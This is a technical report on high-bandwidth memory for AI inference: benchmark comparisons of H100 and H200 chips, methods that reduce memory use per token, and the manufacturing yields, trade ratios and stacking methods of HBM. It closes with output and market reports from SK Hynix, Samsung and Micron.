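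### The H100 against the H200

The H100 and H200 share a processor design, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of memory. In published results, the H200's output is 28% to 115% higher than the H100's.

In the March 2024 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia reports that the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 28% faster than the H100 at the same 700 watts. With special cooling and a limit of 1,000 watts, the gain was 43% to 45%. Both gains are well short of the 1.9 times speedup in Nvidia's preliminary figures. According to Nvidia, arithmetic limited the H200 in this test, so the better memory had shifted the bottleneck from memory to arithmetic. That also explains why extra power helped.

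The highest figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, a benchmark page that compares the chips at equal speed per user. These figures are for 8-bit precision, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

| Speed for each user | H100, tokens per second per chip | H200, tokens per second per chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 tokens per second | 1,848 | 3,310 | 79% |
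| 58 tokens per second | 1,171 | 2,516 | 115% |
| 78 tokens per second | 877 | 1,864 | 112% |

All three gains are larger than the increase in either bandwidth (43%) or capacity (76%). One reason is that the weights take 70 GB on either chip, which leaves about 10 GB for caches on a single H100 and about 71 GB, seven times as much, on a single H200. But SemiAnalysis lists only 25% to 60% more simultaneous requests on the H200, so larger batches can't fully explain the gains. The H200 probably also needed fewer chips for each copy of the model and lost less time to communication between them. Nvidia gives this as one reason for the H200's gain in MLPerf, where Nvidia no longer had to split the model across chips.

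*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured energy use on the two chips. Dense models with 1 to 8 billion weights used 16% to 39% less energy per token on the H200. Results for mixture-of-experts models were mixed, and in one setting the H200 used 22% more. This comparison is a weaker test of memory because the study's H200 also had a lower power limit and a different host computer.

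Varying capacity without also changing bandwidth is harder. *TokenJoule* (2026) does so by simulating an A100 serving a large Qwen3 model and replacing the GPU's HBM with larger but less efficient memory of the same bandwidth. When each user gets more than 20 tokens per second, batches are small and the extra capacity does not increase speed. Below that rate, the larger memory yields up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule. This simulated result agrees with the theory that capacity matters most to operators who can accept slow output.

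These comparisons show that better memory raises output substantially when users want speed or prompts are long, and much less when the arithmetic units are already busy. An operator who replaced every H100 with an H200 might increase its output by a third or double it, depending on how much speed its customers want and how long their prompts are.

### Methods that reduce memory use per token

Changing the KV cache's design has brought the largest savings. Llama 3 8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token context takes 68.7 GB in Llama 2 7B, where each head has its own set, and 17.2 GB in Llama 3 8B, where four heads share each set. Sharing also increases the number of operations the processor does per byte. Recasens and colleagues measured 0.5 to 1 operation per byte in an OPT model with separate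 sets and about 4 in Mistral-7B, which shares them. According to Patel and Singh, grouped-query attention keeps most of the quality of the design with separate sets. Sharing a single set among all heads saves more memory but reduces quality somewhat.

DeepSeek's latent attention stores one short compressed list of numbers for each token and layer instead of the full keys and values. Patel and Singh put the saving at roughly tenfold compared with separate heads, with equal or better quality. Developers have to build latent attention or grouped-query attention into a model during training, so operators can't simply switch either one on. Grouped-query attention is already the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, so a forecast that counts it as a future saving would count it twice.

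Storing numbers in fewer bits is easier to do with an existing model. The example accelerator from the theory section holds 13 tasks of 100,000 tokens each. Going from 8 to 4 bits in the cache would make room for 26 tasks and double total output to about 735 tokens per second, assuming the conversion takes no time. Using fewer bits reduces accuracy, but for weights the better methods get down to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss, according to Patel and Singh. Numbers computed while the model runs, including keys and values, are harder to shorten because in models above roughly 7 billion weights a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest.

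In theory, 4-bit weights should make decode on the L4 nearly four times as fast as 16-bit weights, but Chen measured much smaller gains with some software. One common method cut the time per token from 62.3 ms to only 59.4 ms because it expands the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. Another, using code written for an older type of chip, took 45.2 ms. ExLlamaV2, whose code suits the L4, took 17.4 ms. An H100, which rents for more than ten times as much, took 11.8 ms, but it was running 16-bit weights and would presumably gain from shorter ones too.

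Operators can also remove weights. Nvidia zeroed weights in a regular pattern throughout Llama 2 70B, which made the model 37% smaller and let it fit on one H100. Throughput rose by 33%, and the model still met the benchmark's strictest accuracy target, 99.9% of the original score, but its answers were shorter. Nvidia also cut whole attention heads and layers from a smaller model, GPT-J, which raised throughput by nearly 40%. After retraining, the model kept 98.5% of its original accuracy.

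Sparse attention keeps the whole cache in memory but, for each new token, reads only the parts for the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. If each of the 13 tasks in the example read 2,000 tokens' worth of cache instead of 100,000, a step would read 74 GB instead of 283 GB, and total output would rise from 367 to about 1,400 tokens per second. Real gains would be smaller, because choosing the tokens also takes some reading. No more tasks would fit in memory, since any earlier token might be needed later and has to stay there. Quality could also suffer, because the model may skip a passage that turns out to matter.

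In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them, which produces more tokens per read of the weights and cache. The usual checking rule preserves the large model's output probabilities, so in principle no quality is lost. In the long-context example, the arithmetic units run at 3% of their peak, which leaves ample room to check four drafted tokens per task. If three tokens survived each check on average, total output would almost triple, before accounting for the time spent drafting. With 1,330 short conversations, the same accelerator is already compute-bound, so the checking would slow it down. The method therefore helps most with long tasks and small batches, where the memory limit is tightest.

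Moving the idle caches of waiting agents to the host computer's ordinary memory frees HBM for other tasks. *BOOST* (2026) also reads ordinary memory and HBM at the same time. It uses Nvidia's GH200, which links a GPU with 96 GB of HBM to a CPU with 480 GB of ordinary memory. The link adds only about 10% to the GPU's bandwidth, but output rose by 31% on average when batches could grow to fill the added memory, so most of the gain must have come from the larger batches.

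Instead of moving an idle cache, a system can delete it and process the whole context again later. A link like the GH200's could return a 100,000-token cache from the example in about 0.04 seconds, while recomputing it would take at least 2.8 seconds of the accelerator's full arithmetic capacity. In DeepSeek's account of its serving system, which Wang and colleagues cite, users sent 608 billion prompt tokens in a day, and the system already had caches for 342 billion of them, or 56%. However, Wang and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficient reuse may need up to four times as much memory for caches.

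These savings overlap, so an operator can't multiply the individual gains to get a total. For example, once sparse attention has cut cache reading to almost nothing, a 4-bit cache no longer speeds up each step, though it still makes room for more tasks.

### Whether savings relieve the shortage

Software improvements could ease the HBM shortage by getting more output from each gigabyte. On the Llama 2 70B benchmark, the H100's output rose by a factor of 1.5 in one year with no change to the hardware, according to AIwire (2025). *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) attributes about a doubling of output in the earlier step from Nvidia's A100 generation to the H100 to the hardware, and a further factor of 2 to 2.3 to software changes (8-bit numbers and better batching).

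A common argument is that cheaper tokens lead people to use more of them, which economists call a rebound effect. The best evidence is that average context length grew fourfold in two years, according to a figure that Wang and colleagues cite. Software gains of 1.5 times a year would come to only 2.25 times over the same period. The two trends are connected, because shrinking the cache let developers offer longer contexts. With GPT-3's cache design, a single context of 128,000 tokens would not fit on a B300.

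Longer outputs add to the demand more than their token count suggests, because the model has to read a longer cache for each new token. Vellaisamy and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 8,192 tokens for each of 16 requests and found that each token took 4.3 times as much energy as in answers of 128 tokens. An answer 64 times as long used about 275 times the energy. Their software was not a tuned serving engine, so energy per token probably rises less in practice, though it still rises.

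The HBM shortage began despite techniques that reduce memory use, which also suggests that such savings don't end shortages. The International Energy Agency dates the shortage to 2025, when grouped-query attention was already standard and DeepSeek was already serving models with compressed caches.

None of this proves that the savings caused the extra demand. Companies might have wanted longer contexts and more agents anyway, and the shortage might have been worse without the savings. Better evidence would come from an operator that cut its price after a technical improvement and published its token volumes before and after. If token volume rose by more than enough to offset the memory saved per token, total demand for memory would have gone up. The figures on context length can't settle this because they don't separate the effects of lower costs and better models.

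The number of AI systems that can run at once also depends on how customers use the memory saved. Suppose a 4-bit cache lets an accelerator run 26 tasks instead of 13. If customers start more tasks, HBM stays scarce but twice as many tasks are running. If they instead double the context of each task to 200,000 tokens, the accelerator is back to 13 tasks, though the longer contexts may make each AI researcher more useful. The growth in context lengths suggests that some of the savings have been used this way.

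Some of the easier software gains may also be running out. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* reports that open-source serving engines reached about 90% of the speed of Nvidia's own software on one H200 benchmark, up from between 60% and 80% in the previous round. Operators who were using slow software can still catch up, but only once. Gains from new model designs are harder to predict, and latent attention shows that a single design change can improve performance as much as several years of tuning.

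### From test machines to fleets

Most of these experiments used one GPU and a model small enough to fit on it. DeepSeek's figures give some idea of how the results carry over to a large system. Wang and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's system used about 764 GPUs for prefill and 1,051 for decode. The decode GPUs generated 168 billion tokens a day, or about 1,850 tokens per second per GPU, averaged over the full day.

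Given that average, DeepSeek was probably running large batches, closer to the conditions in the two studies by Recasens and colleagues than to Chen's single requests. Siavashi and colleagues state that services rarely run 25 or more requests together, because users would have to wait too long. But with 25 requests on each GPU, every DeepSeek user would have received 74 tokens per second around the clock. If they received 20, which is still faster than most people read, each GPU was serving more than 90 users at a time.

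The figures also show how much good batching can reduce the GPU time needed for decode. Excluding prompt tokens read from stored caches, each prefill GPU processed about 350 million tokens a day and each decode GPU wrote about 160 million, so a written token took a little over twice as much GPU time as a prompt token. For a single user on one accelerator, the difference would be several hundredfold. An operator without DeepSeek's compressed cache and large pool of users would see a wider gap than DeepSeek did.

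The connections between chips also affect a fleet's output, and tests on one GPU don't measure them. AIwire reports that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs, produced up to 30 times the output of eight H200s on Llama 3.1 405B, or up to 3.3 times as much per GPU. Memory bandwidth per GPU is only 1.7 times as high, so a forecast based on bandwidth alone would have predicted about half that output per GPU. Faster links and shorter number formats probably account for much of the difference.

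The number of operations that attention performs per byte should transfer to fleets better than absolute speeds or percentage gains. It depends on the model's design and the cache's number format, so it will be the same on one GPU or ten thousand. Speeds and percentage gains depend on the software, the prompts and how long users will wait. Such differences can change an H100's speed on the same model by a factor of more than 500.

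The profiling studies also kept their GPUs supplied with work, using synthetic text or logs of ordinary chats. Demand on a fleet varies, and the fleet needs enough memory for its busiest hours. AI research agents would pause often, so the HBM each one occupies would depend heavily on how well the operator moves idle caches in and out, and a test with steady chat traffic can't measure that.

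## Why HBM takes more wafers and loses more chips than ordinary memory

The supply of HBM depends on how much usable memory a factory gets from each silicon wafer. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the trade ratio between HBM and DDR5 is 3 to 1, so a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5. Some of the extra area goes to circuits and connections that DDR5 doesn't need, and chips that fail during manufacture probably account for much of the rest.

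### From wafer to tested stack

The first steps in making HBM are much the same as for any DRAM. Machines build memory cells and wiring on a 300 mm silicon wafer, and stray particles or small errors ruin some of the dies. Each die has spare rows and columns of cells that makers use to replace faulty ones, so a die can have several defects and still work.

Patel and colleagues think that HBM makers have more trouble with yield at this stage than in stacking, mainly because of power delivery. The upper dies in a stack get all their current through the dies below, and DRAM needs a lot of current because it must keep refreshing its cells to keep their data. If the voltage drops too far on the way up, the upper dies don't work properly. SK Hynix put almost six times as many vertical connections into its HBM3E dies, which reduced the voltage loss by up to 75%.

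The maker then etches holes for the through-silicon vias and fills them with copper. A badly filled hole can ruin a die, and every hole takes up space that could have held memory cells. Every die in a stack needs vias except the top one, which has nothing above it. Patel and colleagues call the tools for this step the main bottleneck in converting a DDR line to HBM, so the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers it can put vias into.

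At this point the wafer is still 775 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) thick, and the copper doesn't reach the back. The maker attaches the wafer to a carrier and grinds the back away until the copper shows. This leaves about 50 µm for a 16-high stack. Dies this thin bend and crack easily, and some break. The maker also adds tiny solder bumps, which ordinary DRAM doesn't need, to both faces of the wafer and inspects their shape with cameras.

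Testing the dies before stacking saves a lot of memory. If 90% of dies work, only 28% of stacks made from 12 untested dies would have no bad dies. If a test catches 95% of the bad dies before stacking, that share rises to 94%. Dies that fail the test are still lost, but losing one die is a small loss compared with losing a whole stack.

The base die comes from a separate wafer. *HBM Base Die, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes its move, with HBM4, to the processes of foundries, the factories that make logic chips. Micron still makes its own base die for HBM4, according to its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Base dies made at a foundry take no wafers away from DRAM, but every failed stack wastes a base die.

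Next, a machine stacks the DRAM dies on the base die. The vias are about 40 µm apart, so the machine has to position each die to within a few micrometres, or even less than one. It also has to press evenly, because a slight warp in one layer carries over into the layers above. A single bad joint can make the whole stack worthless, including dies that passed their own tests.

The maker then tests the finished stack for speed, power and heat. If a 12-high stack fails this final test, the maker loses 12 DRAM dies, a base die and the work of joining them. Faults that the test misses are even more expensive. If 1% of stacks had a hidden fault, about 8% of accelerators with eight stacks would contain at least one faulty stack. Some faults appear only in use, and Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the most common cause of GPU failures in data centres.

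### What makes up the trade ratio

Micron has said several times that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, a multiple known as the trade ratio. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave the most specific figures on 25 June 2025, when he put the ratio at about 3 for HBM3E and above 3 for HBM4, moving towards 4 with HBM4E (*MU (2025 - Q3)*, 2025, call transcript). On 17 December 2025, Micron gave the 3-to-1 figure and added that the ratio "only increases" in later generations. Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, said on 20 May 2026 that the ratio was more than three (Otto, 2026, *Micron*, S&P Global note). In August 2026, the Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni put the overhead at about three times and said it was "definitely not getting better", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*.

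These statements agree, but they all come from Micron, which benefits when customers believe that memory is hard to make. The physical reasons it gives are convincing, though. Sreeramaneni traced most of the overhead to how HBM reaches its bandwidth. A DRAM die is divided into banks, which are blocks of cells that can work at the same time, and each bank needs its own control circuits and data paths. A DDR5 die has 32 banks. HBM3E has 128 and HBM4 has 256, according to ServeTheHome. One HBM3E die can deliver 256 GB/s, compared with about 8 GB/s for a DDR5 die, and the wiring and power lines this requires take up area that stores no data.

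In a comparison by Patel and colleagues, one of SK Hynix's DDR4 dies stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 stores 0.16. HBM3 therefore needs 1.85 times the area per bit, before counting failed chips. Other losses would have to add a factor of about 1.6 to reach Micron's ratio of 3. Lower yield alone could account for that factor if the share of silicon that became saleable memory were only 62% as large for HBM as for ordinary DRAM. This split is rough because Micron's ratio compares HBM3E with DDR5, while the density figures are for SK Hynix's HBM3 and DDR4.

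It is also unclear whether Micron's 3-to-1 ratio includes failed chips. Sreeramaneni explains the ratio by the design of the die, which suggests a ratio of areas, but Bhatia spoke of wafer capacity per bit, which could also include yield. If the ratio covers only area, HBM takes more than three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory. If it already includes yield, a forecast that divides wafer output by three and then subtracts failed stacks counts the same loss twice.

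The ratio also depends on which manufacturing process each product uses. Micron builds HBM4 on its 1-beta process, while a growing share of its other DRAM uses the newer 1-gamma, which fits about 30% more bits into the same area. If the ratio is 3 against DDR5 on 1-beta, it is 3.9 for the same HBM against DDR5 on 1-gamma. Some of the reported increase for HBM4 may come from this difference. A further increase for HBM4E, which Micron will build on 1-gamma, must instead come from growing overhead in the HBM design itself.

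A higher trade ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer gigabytes of HBM per wafer, because the ratio compares HBM with DDR5, and DDR5 output per wafer can rise too. If 1-gamma gives 30% more DDR5 per wafer and the ratio rises from 3 to 4, a wafer would give about 2.5% less HBM than before. Almost all the benefit of the new process would then go into higher bandwidth, and making more gigabytes of HBM would take more wafers.

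### How yield compounds

Adding layers increases the number of joints that can fail. If each added layer succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the stack, then

share of stacks that work = p^n

where n is the number of DRAM dies. The table shows the results for three success rates.

| Success rate per layer | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
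| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

Going from 12-high to 16-high stacks raises the number of DRAM dies needed per working gigabyte by 4% if each bonding step has a 99% yield, and by 13% if the yield is 97%. A maker with good bonding can therefore offer taller stacks with few extra wafers, while one with poor bonding loses a significant part of its output. Going back from 12-high to 8-high would give the weaker maker 13% more working memory from the same dies.

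Patel and colleagues do the same calculation at 99% and get 92% for 8 layers and 87% for 12, slightly below the 89% the formula gives for 12. The 87% may be a slip, but they also point out that real yields fall faster than the formula predicts. A small tilt that is harmless in one layer can add up over several layers until a joint higher up fails.

Other simplifications make the formula too pessimistic. It treats failures as independent, but bad joints probably cluster. If one faulty heating cycle ruins five joints in the same stack, the maker loses one stack, whereas five separate faults could have ruined five stacks. The formula also leaves out repair, though designers can include spare vias so that a stack may work despite a bad connection.

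The formula assumes that every die was good before stacking, so its result must be multiplied by the yield of the dies themselves. If 90% of dies pass their test and 69% of 12-high stacks work, only 62% of the original dies end up in a product. That matches the figure needed to explain a trade ratio of 3, but so would many other combinations of die and stack yields.

About 450 dies the size of SK Hynix's finished HBM4 part fit on a wafer, and the true number is a little higher because the dies inside are slightly smaller. If nothing failed, 450 dies of 3 GB each would make 37 stacks of 12, enough for 4.6 Rubin accelerators with eight stacks each. If only 60% of the dies end up in working stacks, the same wafer supplies 2.8 accelerators. A factory that raised this share from 60% to 75% would produce a quarter more HBM without building new capacity.

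### How makers join the dies

SK Hynix stacks all the dies with solder bumps between them, heats the stack once to melt the solder, and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens. The industry calls this mass reflow moulded underfill. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press each new die down with heat, so a 12-high stack takes 12 rounds of bonding. Patel and colleagues consider SK Hynix's method much more productive for this reason.

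A third method, hybrid bonding, joins the copper of one die directly to the copper of the next, with no solder bumps. The table compares how the methods deal with the main physical problems.

| Method | Heat | Warping | Stack height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moulded underfill | The compound carries heat away better than film, and extra bumps can help | No pressure holds the dies flat while the solder melts | Bumps and compound take up space between dies |
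| Film with heat and pressure | The film carries heat less well | Pressure steadies each die but can damage its bumps | Bumps and film take up space between dies |
| Hybrid bonding | A one-time improvement, since nothing separates the dies | Dies must be extremely flat and clean | No gap, so more or thicker dies fit |

The two methods that use bumps are running out of vertical space. An HBM4 stack can be at most 775 µm high, up from 720 µm for HBM3E. A 12-high stack has 13 dies including the base, which leaves about 60 µm for each die and the gap next to it. A 16-high stack leaves only 46 µm. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* reports that SK Hynix packaging engineer Jaesik Lee gave a thickness of about 50 µm for the DRAM dies alone, so the dies in a 16-high stack must be thinner than that. Lee said the main difficulty in making 16-high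 stacks is filling gaps half as wide as before while keeping such thin dies flat.

Thinner dies also make the stack hotter because they contain proportionally more oxide, which conducts heat worse than silicon. Faster signals release more heat in the same space. SK Hynix calculates that the thermal burden has grown 2.2-fold over the generations it compared. It has developed blocks that draw heat out of the stack, but it can't add them to any generation already in design.

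Hybrid bonding would help with height and heat, but makers keep putting it off. In May 2025 Samsung publicly committed to using it for HBM4, but the higher limit on stack height then removed the immediate need. By August 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that expectations were moving to HBM4E, and a year later Lee said it would not be ready before HBM5. Industry sources claimed in March 2026 that SK Hynix had ordered its first hybrid bonding system for mass production, a single line costing about $15 million.

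The delay is understandable because makers already find it hard to get acceptable yields when bonding two dies this way, and a 16-high stack needs 16 such joints. If 97% of joints succeeded, a maker would lose 39% of its stacks, and few makers would accept that loss while solder still works.

For 20-high stacks, the industry is discussing a height limit of 825 to 900 µm. Even at 900 µm, each layer would have only 43 µm, less than in today's 16-high stacks. According to iTiger's *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates*, Micron considers 16 layers feasible but sees unsolved problems at 20, including heat, mechanical strength and yield. The newsletter Fireside Alpha compared the three makers' talks at Hot Chips 2026 and found that the companies largely agree on the problems but plan to solve them differently. These different plans lower the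 risk that one wrong choice would hold back the whole supply.

The bonding machines are another weak point. Until late 2024, SK Hynix bought all of its HBM bonding machines from one Korean company, Hanmi. After SK Hynix ordered some from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service staff from SK Hynix's factories in April 2025. Patel and colleagues thought that production of SK Hynix's most important products could have stopped within months or even weeks if they had stayed away. SK Hynix placed a small new order with Hanmi, and service resumed.

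### Larger dies in HBM4E and HBM5

On 29 October 2026, Samsung told investors that HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies than earlier generations and need more steps to make their metal wiring. It said both limit supply, according to the Korean report *Next year's HBM sold out* (Kwon, 2026). This statement from a competitor supports Micron's claim that the overhead keeps growing.

A larger die reduces output in two ways: fewer dies fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose a wafer has one fatal defect per 10 square centimetres and a die grows by 20% from 1.4 square centimetres, about the size of SK Hynix's HBM4 part. The share of good dies falls from 87% to 85%, and the number of good dies per wafer falls by 19%.

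The extra wiring steps reduce the number of wafers a factory can finish each month with the same equipment. Each metal layer adds rounds of depositing, patterning and polishing, so every wafer occupies the machines for longer. A trade ratio measured in wafer area doesn't include this loss, so for later generations even a correct ratio may understate how much ordinary memory a factory gives up to make HBM.

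However, the new dies also hold more data. According to Mujtaba's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026), SK Hynix has shown a 12-layer HBM4E stack that holds 48 GB, or 4 GB per die, compared with 3 GB in its 12-layer HBM4. If the new die were 20% larger than the old one, a wafer with the same defect rate would still give about 8% more gigabytes. Samsung did not give the size of its new dies in the remarks that Kwon reports, so they don't show whether HBM output per wafer will rise or fall.

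The outlook for HBM5 is less certain. Samsung has promised twice the performance of HBM4E, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* suggests the number of data connections could double again, to 4,096. When HBM4 doubled the connections, it also doubled the number of independent channels behind them, to 32 (Sean, 2026, *HBM3E vs HBM4*). Another doubling of the connections would probably take up still more of the die.

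Samsung's management also seems to expect trouble. *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's chip chief warned executives not to treat success with HBM4 as proof that Samsung had fully recovered, and describes the next generation as harder to make in volume.

### How far outsiders can check yields

Outsiders can check the area part of the trade ratio fairly well, because firms such as TechInsights buy accelerators, take the stacks apart and can measure the dies. But they can't determine yield from finished products, because the failed dies and stacks never leave the factory.

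HBM makers rarely publish yield percentages. Micron said in June 2025 that its yield on 12-high HBM3E was "progressing extremely well", and Mehrotra added that it was improving faster than the yield on 8-high stacks had. In December 2025 Micron expected "high yields" for HBM4, and by May 2026 Bhatia was describing improvements ahead of expectations. These statements are probably true, since a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. But outsiders can't tell from them whether yields started at 40% or 80%.

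In October 2026 Samsung reported that its 4-nanometre base die for HBM4 had reached one of the best yields in the history of its foundry business, even though mass production had only just begun. The claim covers only that logic chip, and Samsung could lose many finished stacks even if every base die worked.

Yield percentages in the press have a similar problem, because "yield" can refer to different stages. In the earlier example, 90% of dies passed their test, 69% of stacks worked and 62% of the original dies reached a product. A journalist could correctly call any of these the yield. Unnamed sources seldom give enough detail to tell which stage their figures describe, and competitors, suppliers and investors have reasons to pass on flattering or damaging numbers. Without official figures for comparison, nobody outside the companies can tell how accurate such reports have been.

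In August 2025, Patel and colleagues described Samsung's yields as worse than those of SK Hynix and Micron, and expected its habit of promising the most ambitious technology to leave it even further behind. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Kwon, Samsung believed its share of the HBM market had caught up with its share of the DRAM market. The forecast was wrong, but the judgement about yields may still have been right at the time, because Samsung could have improved its yields since then, or gained market share by starting more wafers and accepting the losses.

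Yield is also hard to infer from profit margins. Micron expected a gross margin of about 81% for the whole company in the quarter to May 2026, according to Otto. If HBM had the same margin, a drop in yield from 70% to 60% would raise the cost of each working stack by a sixth but reduce the margin only from 81% to 78%. A small price increase would hide the change.

An analyst could instead estimate yield by dividing the gigabytes a maker ships by the gigabytes its wafers could have produced. This requires the number of wafers started, which most outsiders can only estimate. If that estimate is 20% too high, the calculated yield is about a sixth too low. Any forecast of accelerator numbers that starts from wafers carries this uncertainty. Starting from gigabytes shipped avoids it, because shipments already exclude failed chips.

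## What SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron report about their output

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron publish revenue, the extent of their contracts and general remarks about yield. They seldom publish how many gigabytes of HBM they ship. Banks and market researchers try to estimate what the companies leave out.

### SK Hynix

SK Hynix was already making HBM in volume when the AI boom began. It started mass production of HBM3 in June 2022 and supplied it for Nvidia's H100. Its faster bonding method probably also helped the company. Samsung, its main rival, then took a long time to get its next product qualified at Nvidia.

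SK Hynix still had 56.4% of world HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research firm IDC. INDmoney, an investment platform, quotes the figure from SK Hynix's US share prospectus. Counterpoint, another research firm, put the share at 58%.

In October 2025 SK Hynix said it would start shipping HBM4 before the end of that year, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*. But in June 2026 TrendForce reported that SK Hynix had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals, which delayed customer approval. Mass production slipped to the third quarter, and SK Hynix moved some of its capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM, according to *Samsung Expected to Pass SK Hynix in HBM Revenue* (Kwon, 2026).

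On 28 October 2026, SK Hynix told investors that it was shipping 12-high HBM4 on the schedule it had agreed with its main customers. This is consistent with TrendForce's account, because customers can agree to a later schedule and Nvidia had changed its production plans for Rubin. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter.

SK Hynix also said that its HBM4 yield was above plan and that it had raised its target, according to *SK Hynix: "DRAM and HBM Sold Out Through 2029"* (Kwon and Park, 2026). Outsiders can't turn this into a number without knowing the plan. A week later, *SK Hynix's HBM4 Yield Rises to the 60% Range* (Cho, 2026) put the yield in the mid-60s per cent.

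If the 65% yield is the share of finished 12-high stacks that work, each layer succeeds about 96.5% of the time. If it is the share of all dies that end up in a working stack, and 90% of dies pass their own test, each layer succeeds 97.3% of the time. In both cases, raising the yield to 80% would give SK Hynix 23% more HBM4 from the same wafers.

SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies. The agreements usually run for five years and together cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Dong (2026), in *Demand Is Twice Supply!*, adds that they set a price range and include deposits.

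SK Hynix also said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. It counted both the volume under signed agreements and the demand it was still discussing with customers. The company considers these talks very likely to end in orders because they concern specific purchase plans, but its long-term agreements may leave almost half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity uncovered. The claim is firmer for HBM in 2027, because SK Hynix has already settled volumes and prices with its main customers for that year.

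SK Hynix also said that customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, which it attributed partly to their preference for its products. This doesn't mean that the world needs twice as much HBM as it has, because customers may be asking SK Hynix for HBM that its rivals could make. SK Hynix had about half the market in the second quarter of 2026. If customers needed 100 units in total, and SK Hynix could make 50 and its two rivals the other 50, customers who all preferred SK Hynix might ask it for all 100, twice its supply, even though there was no shortage.

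In 2025, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with SK Hynix for Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. SK Hynix said at the time that OpenAI was asking for more than twice the world's HBM capacity, measured in wafers. The letter shows that OpenAI had very large plans, but it was not an order, and no supplier could have filled it. Adding it to other customers' requests would greatly overstate what buyers were ready to pay for.

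### Samsung

Samsung is the largest DRAM maker, but it struggled to sell HBM3E to Nvidia, the most important customer. Nvidia tests each supplier's stacks with its own processors before it buys them in volume. In May 2024 Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had failed these tests because it ran too hot and used too much power. Samsung denied this and said testing was going well. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Samsung needed a new design, which suggests that the problem went beyond a few bad batches. In September 2025 Korean newspapers reported that Samsung's 12-high HBM3E had passed.

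The delay affected Samsung's whole memory business. Samsung lost first place in DRAM revenue to SK Hynix in the first quarter of 2025, and Counterpoint attributes the loss to Samsung's trouble supplying HBM, according to *Samsung's DRAM Market Share at 38%* (Kwon Dong-jun, 2026). Samsung later regained the lead.

The order was reversed with HBM4, which Samsung began shipping in volume in February 2026, months before SK Hynix. TrendForce had expected SK Hynix to be the largest HBM4 supplier early on, but by October people in the industry were saying that Samsung made the most HBM4 and supplied more of it to Nvidia than its rivals did, according to *Samsung Passes $100 Billion in the Third Quarter* (Park, 2026).

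In July 2026, Samsung forecast that its HBM4 sales would more than triple in the third quarter and make up well over 60% of its HBM revenue in the second half of the year (Joseph Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*). HBM4 revenue did more than triple in the third quarter, but it made up about 60% of HBM revenue, so its share has to rise in the fourth quarter to meet the second-half forecast.

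Kwon reports that by 29 October Samsung had sold all its HBM supply for 2027 at prices that met its target, and customers were still asking for more. Samsung had signed multi-year agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten others, some of them close to signing. The agreements extend beyond AI to makers of phones, cars and network equipment. Samsung wants them to cover 60–70% of its capacity in 2030.

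Samsung's quarterly report of 16 November suggests that its memory revenue grew mostly because prices rose. Its average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above the 2025 average, according to *Samsung's Nine-Month Revenue Passes 500 Trillion Won* (Park, 2026). Memory revenue in those nine months was 336 trillion won, compared with 104 trillion in all of 2025. At an annual rate, revenue was 4.3 times the 2025 level and the average price was 3.7 times as high, so Samsung sold only about 16% more memory. This estimate is rough because it combines DRAM with flash storage and because a shift to more expensive products also raises the average price.

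The same report puts the utilisation of Samsung's memory lines at 100%. That figure compares the hours the lines ran with the hours they could have run. It suggests that Samsung had no idle lines to switch on, but it doesn't measure how many working chips the lines produced.

### Did Samsung overtake SK Hynix?

In October 2026, the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue for the first time in this boom. It put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33% from the second quarter, and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11%.

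Bernstein worked from South Korea's export statistics, which Kwon describes. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, while SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, so exports from each region give an idea of each company's sales. This method doesn't depend on what the companies choose to tell investors.

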